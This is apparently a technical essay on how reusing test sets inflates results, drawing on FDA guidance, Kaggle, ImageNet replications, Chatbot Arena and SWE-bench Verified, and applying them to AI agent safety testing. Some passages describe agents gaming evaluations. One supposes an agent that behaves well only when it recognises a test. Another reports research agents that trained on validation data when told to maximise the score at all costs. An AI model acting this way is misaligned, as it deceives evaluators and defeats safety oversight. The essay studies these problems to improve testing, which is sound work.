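A crude model of repair helps explain what a pass after many attempts is worth. Suppose an agent has one fault, and in each round the developer tries a fix and reruns the test. The fix cures the fault with probability c. It hides the fault with probability h, so the test no longer triggers the fault, but the fault still causes failures elsewhere in the population. Otherwise the test fails again and the developer tries another fix.

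The chance that the first pass comes in round t through a cure is (1 − c − h)^(t − 1) × c. The chance that it comes in round t through hiding is the same expression with h in place of the last c. The common factor cancels, so the probability that a first pass means a real cure is

c / (c + h)

The probability that a first pass means a cure doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If c is 40% and h is 10%, that probability is 80% whether the pass comes in round 1 or round 10.

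This changes if the developer doesn't know how hard the fault is to cure. Suppose an easy fault has a 40% chance of being cured and a 10% chance of being hidden in each round of fixing, a hard fault has a 2% chance of being cured and the same chance of being hidden, and the two are equally likely at the start. After each round, the retest still detects an easy fault 50% of the time and a hard one 88% of the time, so every failed retest makes a hard fault more likely. After nine failed retests, the odds are about 160 to 1 that the fault is hard.

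| Round of the first pass | Probability that the fault was hard | Probability of a true cure | Probability of a true cure if a fresh test is also clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 68% | 98% |
| 2 | 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 5 | 70% | 36% | 92% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 82% |

The probability of a true cure can't fall below one in six, its value when the fault is certainly hard. The last column assumes that a hidden fault still causes failures in 1% of the population, so 300 new scenarios would reveal it 95% of the time. One fresh test after the tenth round raises the probability of a true cure from 18% to 82%, which is still below the 98% for a developer who passed at once.

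The result assumes that faults that are hard to cure are as easy to hide as other faults. If they were proportionally as much harder to hide as they are to cure, with a 2% chance of a cure and a 0.5% chance of hiding, a pass would again mean a cure with probability 80% in every round. But a developer can patch the scenarios that failed without understanding why they failed, so a fault that is hard to cure is probably not much harder to hide.

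The size of h depends largely on how much feedback the developer gets. If the developer learns only pass or fail, and a failed repair leaves an agent that fails 1% of scenarios at random, the agent passes 300 scenarios by luck 4.9% of the time. If h is 4.9% in every round for both kinds of fault, the probability that a first pass in round 10 reflects a cure is 32% instead of 18%. If the developer reads the transcripts and patches the failures one by one, h could be close to 1.

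This is consistent with the worked limit of 1.8% after ten runs with pass/fail feedback, even when nine runs have failed. The limit means that, before testing starts, a series of bad versions is unlikely to produce any clean run. The model applies to a developer who already has a clean run and wants to know how it came about.

### One yes or no for each update

Makers of medical software face a longer series of tests because they keep updating a product after its release. In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) pointed out that each new version ideally needs new, independent test data, and studied what happens when the test set stays fixed. Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues continued this work in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (2021). Gossmann and Sahiner, as scientists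 at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, later worked on the problem with Feng. Feng and colleagues cite the 2021 paper in arguing that methods based on differential privacy need either very large test sets or a lot of noise, and they look for a method that works on the smaller test sets common in medicine.

Their procedure releases one bit per update, approved or not approved. With T updates, the correction must allow for 2^T − 1 possible versions, as in the worked calculation for a test that stays in use after a pass. The standard correction divides the permitted error equally among them. With 15 updates and a permitted error of 10%, each version's share is about three in a million, a threshold few real improvements could meet on a small test set.

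Feng and colleagues avoid much of this loss by recycling the error allowance, which is the permitted 10% chance of approving at least one unacceptable version. If an approved version is acceptable, its share of the 10% is unused. If it isn't, the error has already happened, and later ones don't count against the 10%. Either way, its share can pass to later versions. With three updates there are seven possible versions, and each starts with 1.43%. If the first update is approved and 80% of its share passes to the next, as in the weights the researchers used, the next one has a threshold of 2.57%.

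They add two refinements for updates that resemble each other. One accounts for the overlap between successive versions in a run of rejections. In the other, the developer specifies in advance exactly how to produce hypothetical updates, such as which new data to add and how to retrain. The evaluators run these updates on the test set but never release the results. The more closely the real updates follow the plan, the less the developer loses to the correction.

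Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on a simulated developer who tries to overfit. The test set had 100 cases, the developer proposed 50 changes, and the starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. When a change was approved, the developer pushed further in the same direction. If each change only had to pass an ordinary test at the 10% level, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the simulations. The final tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) All the corrected procedures kept the rate of bad approvals at 10%.

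A second simulation had an honest developer who kept retraining on new data, with 800 test cases and 15 tests. On average, two updates passed under the standard correction, 4.5 with recycling alone, and 5.5 with recycling and a written plan. The final models had an AUC of about 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the standard correction. A further comparison used intensive-care records, with models that predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead and 15 tests on the same 500 admissions. The procedures ranked in the same order but differed less, because the models improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

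Each approval raises the AUC required of the next version by 0.01, so successive approvals also give the developer a lower bound on total improvement without revealing a score. Safety testers could do something similar by requiring a clean result on a small sealed set first, then on a larger one after each pass.

For an AI developer, recycling is useful only if the test stays in use after a pass, for example when a company updates an agent it has already released. A developer who stops at the first pass has no later versions to use the recycled allowance on. The guarantee also limits only the chance of a first bad approval. It doesn't limit how many follow, and each of those would be another release of a dangerous system.

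### FDA's conditions for reusing test data

FDA has given manufacturers written advice on reuse since July 2012, now in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (FDA, 2022). It covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as possible polyps or lung nodules, and it isn't legally binding. FDA discourages repeated use of test data because an algorithm can become tuned to the test set "implicitly or explicitly", but accepts that new cases are difficult to obtain. A manufacturer who wants to reuse cases should show that doing so introduces no unreasonable bias, and FDA recommends five controls:

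- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time;
- retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods;
- put a small, fixed limit on how often any case may serve in an assessment;
- keep a "firewall", so that nobody outside the assessment team, and above all no algorithm developer, sees anything but summary results;
- log every access, with the person, the test conditions and the summary results.

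The log should also show that the manufacturer finalized the algorithm before running the test, and how often it used the same cases to test other versions, including versions with unreported results. The guarantees for a reused test depend on how many versions were tested on it.

By the counting argument, the firewall alone provides little protection. A summary result can be the number of failures, and with that much feedback, ten runs on 300 scenarios leave an upper bound of 17% on the failure rate. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the limit on uses and the random draws from a growing database, and FDA lets the manufacturer decide how many uses to allow.

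FDA also wants manufacturers who reuse cases to report results separately for the reused cases and the new ones. AI safety testers could easily do the same. Suppose an agent fails 4% of scenarios, its developer fixes only those failures, and the next test uses 150 old scenarios and 150 new ones. The agent would fail none of the old scenarios and about six of the new ones. If the repair had worked equally well everywhere, the chance of all six failures landing in the new half would be 1 in 64. Fewer failures would be weaker evidence, and FDA acknowledges that results for the separate groups will be imprecise, but it considers the trend helpful.

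Later FDA documents extend the approach beyond radiology. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the controls that keep test data away from development, and recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. That guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, addresses updates. A manufacturer with such a plan can update its AI software without a new application for each change the plan covers, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

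A plan agreed in advance resembles the list of permitted repairs a safety developer could write before the first run. But the list limits overfitting only because it specifies every possible system before testing. If a plan merely allows "retraining on new data", the retrained model could still depend on earlier test results, so the manufacturer would also need the other controls.

### Applying the rules to AI agents

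An AI developer who has new scenarios for each test, as the reactor's engineers had new demands, can still use the old 300 as a regression test, which checks that a repair worked and broke nothing that used to work. Littlewood and Wright assume that engineers run regression tests in addition to the operational test, and passing them doesn't count towards the 5,635 demands.

Littlewood and Wright worried that a repair could make a system worse. This danger is probably greater for AI agents than for conventional software, because retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure. A cautious developer could count the earlier failures but not the earlier successes. The agent with 12 failures would then need about 1,940 new scenarios without a failure instead of 1,640, a small increase that removes the need to assume the old successes still count.

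An agreed population is harder to establish. The reactor's engineers knew which accidents to simulate and roughly how often each would occur, and a radiology manufacturer can collect consecutive patients from several hospitals. Nobody has a comparable list of the situations an AI agent will meet, and scenario writers work from templates, so even new scenarios may resemble the old ones. Medical developers can learn from development cases and leave the test cases sealed, but an agent's developers often discover a weakness only through the safety test, so they would have to write separate practice scenarios before they could use a firewall.

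Keeping test cases secret also protects a medical test better than it protects a test of an agent. A nodule detector processes a test scan like any other scan, but an agent may recognise that it is being tested. If a repair taught the agent to behave well only when it recognised a test, the fault would stay hidden in every new test it recognised, no matter how many scenarios the evaluators had kept secret.

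## What competitions and public benchmarks show about reuse

The limits in the worked calculation cover the worst case, and developers who aren't trying to exploit a test may do much less damage. Machine learning has a long record of such ordinary reuse. For years, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same few public test sets, and Kaggle contestants submitted thousands of entries that were scored against a single answer key. Two research projects with overlapping teams measured how inaccurate the resulting scores had become.

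### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. ImageNet is a much larger collection with a thousand classes. Researchers competed on both for almost a decade and commonly tuned their models directly on the test images. If this tuning caused a large overfitting gap, the models should do worse on new images from the same source.

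In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that a broad range of models scored 4 to 10 percentage points lower on it than on the original. They took its 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, played the part of the students who had labelled CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they extended the work to ImageNet, using 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr that were uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Paid online workers checked the candidate images under the original instructions.

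Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On ImageNet, the drop equaled about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%.

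Recht and colleagues split the fall in a model's score into three parts:

old score − new score = overfitting gap + distribution shift + chance

Chance can't explain much of it. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most one point. For a single model, nothing separates the other two parts, but a series of models does help. Later models came out of more tuning on the old images, so a growing overfitting gap would make their gains shrink on the new ones. In fact the gains were larger. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was close to

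1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

and on ImageNet the corresponding slope was 1.11. Each point that researchers gained on the old CIFAR-10 images was worth about 1.7 points on the new ones.

This suggests distribution shift, with the new images slightly harder than the originals, and a further experiment showed how easily that can happen. For each ImageNet image, the researchers recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that the image showed its labelled class. They built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, differing only in the selection frequencies they required. Compared with the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on the set that matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on the set that required at least 70% agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the set made from the images with the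 most agreement.

Recht and colleagues note that their data could not exclude one kind of overfitting, in which reuse inflates every model's score by roughly the same amount. The models' ranking and the gains from one model to the next would then still carry over to new data. Detecting this would require new test images drawn at random from the original population. The closest thing to such a set comes from MNIST, an older benchmark of handwritten digits. Researchers recovered its "lost digits", which almost no earlier study had used. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, groups this work with the two replications and concludes that in all of them accuracy was lower on the new data and the better models were still better.

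### The dispute over the size of the fall

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy came from a flaw in how the replication matched the old images. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, but the Flickr candidates had not. An image that eight out of ten workers accept is therefore more likely to be a hard image that was accepted that often by chance if it comes from the Flickr pool than if it comes from ImageNet.

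Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of two-headed coins with a pile of fair ones. If someone flips every coin ten times and discards any that land tails, the two piles will have identical records. But on the next flip, about half of the remaining fair coins will land tails.

They showed each image to 40 workers and got average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first study, the new images had scored slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Those points could come from further distribution shift, overfitting or both.

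The correction makes reuse look less harmful, but it also shows a risk in writing a fresh safety test. Suppose a team replaces an exhausted set of scenarios with new ones, using a few trial runs to match their difficulty to the old set. If the pool of candidates is generally easier than the old test, the new test will be easier too, despite the matching, and a clean result on it will make the agent look safer than it is. If the pool is harder, the team may wrongly conclude that its repairs failed to generalise, when the new test was just more difficult.

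### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of rebuilding a test by splitting each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants submit answers for every item without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. So the public part is a reused test, and the private part works as a fresh test from the same population.

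*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, average public and private accuracy were within 2 points of each other, and the public average was higher about as often as the private one, as would happen by chance. This is also evidence against the uniform loss that the image replications couldn't exclude, since such a loss would have made public scores higher on average. The largest competition received 35,247 submissions without a noticeable effect, although its public test set was large, with 249,344 items.

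Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, who have usually tuned their entries most. Roelofs and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the top 10% of submissions. In a competition to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, the leaders' accuracy was around 55%, and about 1 percentage point higher on the public part than on the private part. In a speech recognition competition, the leaders did slightly better on the private part.

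A stricter analysis found traces of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce a gap as large as the real one. In most of the competitions they examined closely, large gaps were more common than chance would explain. These gaps were most common among the top 10% and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if reuse caused them. The researchers caution that many entrants used the same software, so their entries were not independent. Also, in a test of about 199,000 items, even a tiny systematic difference is detectable. The differences were typically below 1 point.

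Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps:

- a robotics competition whose organisers confirmed that the split wasn't truly random;
- a competition on brain recordings, with about 4,000 test items from only seven people;
- one with a public part of 90 items;
- two with private parts of 209 and 100 items.

Roelofs and colleagues don't count these competitions as examples of adaptive overfitting, because small tests give noisy scores and the gaps narrowed among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

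A safety test of 300 scenarios is much closer in size to the exceptions than to the typical competition. At a true accuracy of 80%, the score on 90 items varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so harm from reuse would be hard to distinguish from chance. The Kaggle results are reassuring for tests with tens of thousands of items but provide little evidence about tests with a few hundred. Scenarios written from shared templates have the same problem as the brain recordings, where 4,000 recordings from seven people reveal little about an eighth person.

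*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study of the site's data, found that public and private scores mostly rise together over a competition, though with considerable variance and sometimes large gaps. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to find signs of the Higgs boson in particle physics data. The team at the top of the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its results showed a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data, and it finished eighth among close to 2,000 participants. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search engines, compared a leaderboard based on 5,793 public queries with results on 45 private ones. The public leader ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the measure, though 45 queries are too few to determine a rank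 precisely.

### Choosing the best of many private tries

Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking of language models. A user types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. New prompts arrive every day, so developers have no fixed set of questions to overfit. They can still make many tries and report only the highest score, which may be partly due to luck.

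In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased variants of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

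How much this raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. In *Our response*, Arena's organisers object that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed between variants. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and say it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

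Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replies, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by submitting many copies and picking the best. With 27 identical copies and the same margins of error, about 21 points either way, the best copy would score about 20 points above its true level on average, enough to pass several competitors.

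Arena's remedy amounts to a fresh test. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes after release. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later Arena policy statement, also requires the released model to be identical to the tested one. The software developer Simon Willison found the organisers' first public reply disappointing because it ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and the information lost when the other models' scores disappear. In a safety test, those missing scores would come from the failed runs.

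Collecting new votes doesn't correct for a model's adaptation to the kind of prompts Arena users write. Companies whose models appear more often on Arena receive more of its users' prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

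A safety test could have the same weakness. An agent trained on many scenarios from the test's population would pass fresh scenarios from that population, and its low failure rate there would be real. But the situations it met in use might differ from those scenarios.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, and its fix must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after having engineers review 1,699 problems and remove the unfair ones. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

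One reason was the quality of the tests. OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests loaded a function by a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

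The other reason was contamination. The projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

Contamination makes flawed tests more misleading. A capable programmer can't guess an arbitrary function name, but a model that has seen the published correction may know it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included the software version that introduced the required feature. The best score had risen by 6 points over the previous six months, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of that rise came from contamination. It now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI, a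 research group that runs its own evaluations, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Neither fault needs repeated feedback to arise, so the case is little evidence of how quickly adaptive reuse exhausts a test. It shows how long a popular test can stay in use while its scores lose their meaning. Scoring errors do more harm when the target is zero failures. A coding model can leave the flawed problems unsolved and still rank first, but if a safety test wrongly scores one acceptable response as a failure, the developer can reach zero failures only by changing the test after seeing the outcome or by training the agent to avoid that acceptable response.

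### Rankings and failure rates

Hardt, who also worked on the Ladder and the Kaggle study, defends benchmarks because their rankings are reliable even when their scores are not. This is a theme of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), a book about why benchmarks have worked despite breaking the rules of statistics. In an essay of the same title, Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

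Rankings also hold up under deliberate misuse of the test set, at least when all models benefit from it equally. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tuned every model directly on the test set and found that the order barely changed.

Hardt doesn't extend the claim to current language models. Nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how much of its training data resembled the test, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data was more like the test. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, including a few weak models can also change the order at the top. Allouah and Duchi's attacks on benchmarks of this kind also produced false winners.

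A reliable ranking helps a safety team choose between two versions of an agent, for example when a company decides whether to replace the current version with an update. But the decision whether to release an agent at all depends on its failure rate. In the results of Recht and colleagues, rankings look much more reliable than error rates.

| Model | Errors on the original images | Errors on the new images | Increase in points | Ratio |
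|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 | 1.6 |

Better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on the new images, which is why Recht and colleagues describe them as more robust, but their error rates grew by a larger factor. If a regulator had allowed an error rate of 2%, the best CIFAR-10 model would have passed on the original images and failed on the new ones, with more than twice the permitted rate, even though it ranked first on both.

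Most of that increase probably came from distribution shift, so it would have happened even if nobody had reused the test. It still shows that scores can be a good guide to which model is better but a poor guide to how often models fail. It is less clear whether a model with no errors on the original images would also make none on the new ones. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 implies that such a model would make errors on 3.7% of the new images. They got a better fit with a curve under which a perfect score on one set means a perfect score on the other. None of their models came close enough to zero errors on ImageNet to test this.

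The Kaggle averages are also less reassuring when the goal is a test with no failures. A difference of 1 point is small for a model that is right 55% of the time, but it's as large as the upper bound on the failure rate after a first run of 300 scenarios with no failures. An average difference near zero combines lucky and unlucky submissions, but a developer who keeps testing until nothing fails will report only the lucky run.

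People also used these tests differently. Kaggle contestants saw the test items but not the answers, and they learned only a total score. The CIFAR-10 test images and labels were public, so anyone could see which images a model got wrong, but researchers generally tuned their models' settings and did not train on the test images. A safety developer who reads the failed transcripts and trains on them is training on the test, and neither the image replications nor the Kaggle study measured the effect of doing that.

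## Experiments that measure the harm done by reusing a test

Competitions and replications show the harm from reuse only after the fact, mixed with the effects of distribution shift and chance. To isolate it, researchers have to use one test in two ways and keep everything else the same. Fregonara and colleagues did this for hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. Textbooks forbid choosing them on the test set, but the practice is common. The labels of the official test sets for ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, are secret, so many researchers tune their models and report their results on the same validation data.

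### Thirty settings, chosen in two ways

Each run of the experiment starts from a pool of labelled examples. The researchers draw a training set from the pool at random, with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. They split the leftovers into a validation half and a test half. Then they draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, train a model with each, and score all 30 models on both halves. From these 30 models they pick the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The gap for the run is

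test score of the model picked on the test half − test score of the model picked on the validation half

The design is paired, so both picks come from the same 30 models and differ only in the data used to pick them. The gap can't be negative, because the model picked on the test half is the one with the highest test score.

On average, this difference equals the overfitting gap. The two halves are interchangeable, so a model picked on one is on average as good as a model picked on the other. The test half played no part in the validation pick, so that model's test score is an unbiased estimate of its quality. If the test pick scores higher, the excess is luck, on average. The two kinds of pick did about equally well on CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues collected, where the validation picks averaged 86.16% and the test picks 86.12%.

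Fregonara and colleagues made 30 such runs for each of eight model architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. The ranges in the table cover the eight architectures. Run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of the validation pick's test score over the 30 runs.

| Benchmark | Test items per run | Mean gap (points) | Run-to-run noise (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
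| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 48% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 13% |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 509 | 1.3–2.8 | 1.8–2.7 | 26% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 20% |

In the runs with no gap, the same model nearly always scored best on both halves, so picking on the test gained nothing. A larger search made little difference. When the researchers reran one network with 100 settings and 10,000 test items, 53% of the runs had no gap, compared with 57% before.

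Choosing settings by their test scores gave a statistically significant advantage in all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, usually after trying only about three settings. But the mean advantage was smaller than the noise in 20 of the 24 combinations on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, and in 15 of the 16 on RTE and CoLA. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but mild.

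Comparing the gap with noise makes test tuning look slightly less harmful than it is, because noise can move a score up or down while the gap only moves it up. Most of the noise is sampling error from the small test. The score of a model that is right 65% of the time varies by about 1.8 points on 736 items, which is what the researchers observed for their best MNIST-1D network. The gaps are therefore roughly half a standard error on the image benchmarks and a little under one on the language tasks. If 30 equally good models made independent mistakes, the best would score about two standard errors above its true accuracy.

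Suppose the same ratio held for a safety test. An agent that fails 5% of the population of scenarios would fail 15 of 300 on average, with a standard error of nearly 4. A developer who tried 30 settings and kept the best would undercount its failures by two to four. That matters to a developer who needs zero failures, but the test would still show about 11 to 13.

Fregonara and colleagues also trained the same models directly on the test items to see how far they could overfit. The best of 30 models scored exactly 100% on both image benchmarks and between 98.9% and 100% on the language tasks. On MNIST-1D, the smallest network had an honest score of 54%. Picking its settings on the test raised that score by 1.3 points, while training it on the test items raised it by 46 points. Across all the benchmarks, picking settings on the test produced at most 9.6% of the gain from training on the test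 items.

The experiment covers only a weak form of reuse. Only the final choice among the 30 settings depends on the test, so the experiment measures the effect of many tries and hardly any leakage. The researchers acknowledge that methods which learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps, and that a single search is weak evidence about the effect of years of reuse by many groups.

### Research agents that learn from each score

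Bertran and colleagues studied a developer who does learn from earlier results, an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. The agent received training data and a starter program. In each round, it changed the program, trained a model, requested the model's score on a hidden validation set and recorded the result. The searches ran for up to several hundred rounds on eight datasets, which ranged from census records and photographs to text for language modelling. Bertran and colleagues also kept a separate holdout set that no agent saw. The validation and holdout scores stayed close together throughout on all eight datasets.

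Their proposed reason is that very little information about the validation set ends up in the final model. They tested this by limiting how much information could get through, first by restricting the agent's output to the short summaries described earlier. Whenever the agent set a new record, another agent condensed its log to at most 32 tokens, and a new agent had to rebuild the model from that summary. For 38 of the 41 record models, the rebuilt version matched the original to within 5%. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

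The summaries are dense jargon, consisting of a type of network, an optimiser and a few numbers. One language-modelling strategy differed from the default settings in about 30 ways and still worked when its summary was compressed to 16 tokens, though its performance collapsed at 8. With a blank summary, the new agent only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries did contain what the search had found.

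The researchers also limited the agent's feedback to one bit per model, telling it only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, this agent did as well on the holdout as one that saw exact scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, within the margins that the counting argument guarantees.

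These agents also had at least 20,000 training examples to learn from. A safety team with only a few hundred practice scenarios would probably be hurt more by getting pass/fail results instead of detailed feedback.

To see whether the agents could overfit at all, Bertran and colleagues then gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On several datasets, the researchers also shrank the validation set, for example from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorising. On every dataset, the agents discovered that they could train on the validation data. For 38 of the 102 record-setting models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

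The summaries exposed this, because new agents that tried to rebuild the models from up to 128 tokens couldn't match the validation score of any of the 38 overfitted models. Their scores followed the holdout scores instead. The check also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 models. The researchers changed several conditions together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. But on three datasets they changed only the instruction and the access, and the agents still trained on the validation data.

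A safety developer could use the same check. After a round of fixes, someone writes a short description of the repair, and a second team that has never seen the scenarios applies it to the old version of the agent. If the rebuilt agent also passes the test, the repair probably didn't depend on details of the failed scenarios. The developer would need a stricter criterion than 5%, because a rebuilt agent that failed 14 of 300 scenarios would still count as a match for one that failed none. The description must also be short relative to the number of failures. In 128 tokens, a developer could list 12 failed scenarios at about ten tokens each, and the second team would patch the agent for those scenarios as the first had.

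### Copies of the test in the training data

A model may have seen a test item once or a thousand times during training. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this variation by researchers at Stanford, the research group EleutherAI and other institutions. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

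With up to about 10 copies of the test data in their training text, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

The gain came entirely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the contaminated models solved fewer than 1 in 1,000, no better than models that had never seen the test. The memorisation was also fragile, since at 1,000 copies, making the model choose its words more randomly could cut its score by a factor of 40. The models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without memorised answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger model would learn from the same items besides their answers.

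After a single copy, almost all of the models predicted the test text better than the estimated limit for any amount of clean training, even though they solved hardly more problems, so a normal score didn't prove that a model was unaffected. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the advantage from contamination can return after it fades. They put five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test into the early part of extra training for models with up to 4 billion parameters. The contaminated models immediately gained an advantage over clean ones, but it faded almost to nothing as they read more than 20 billion tokens of clean text. After further training on separate, uncontaminated problems of the same kind, the contaminated models again scored higher than the clean ones, by more than 2 points in nearly every case.

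When this later training was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked answers, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on related tests that hadn't leaked, so some of what the models had learned from the test items was useful more generally.

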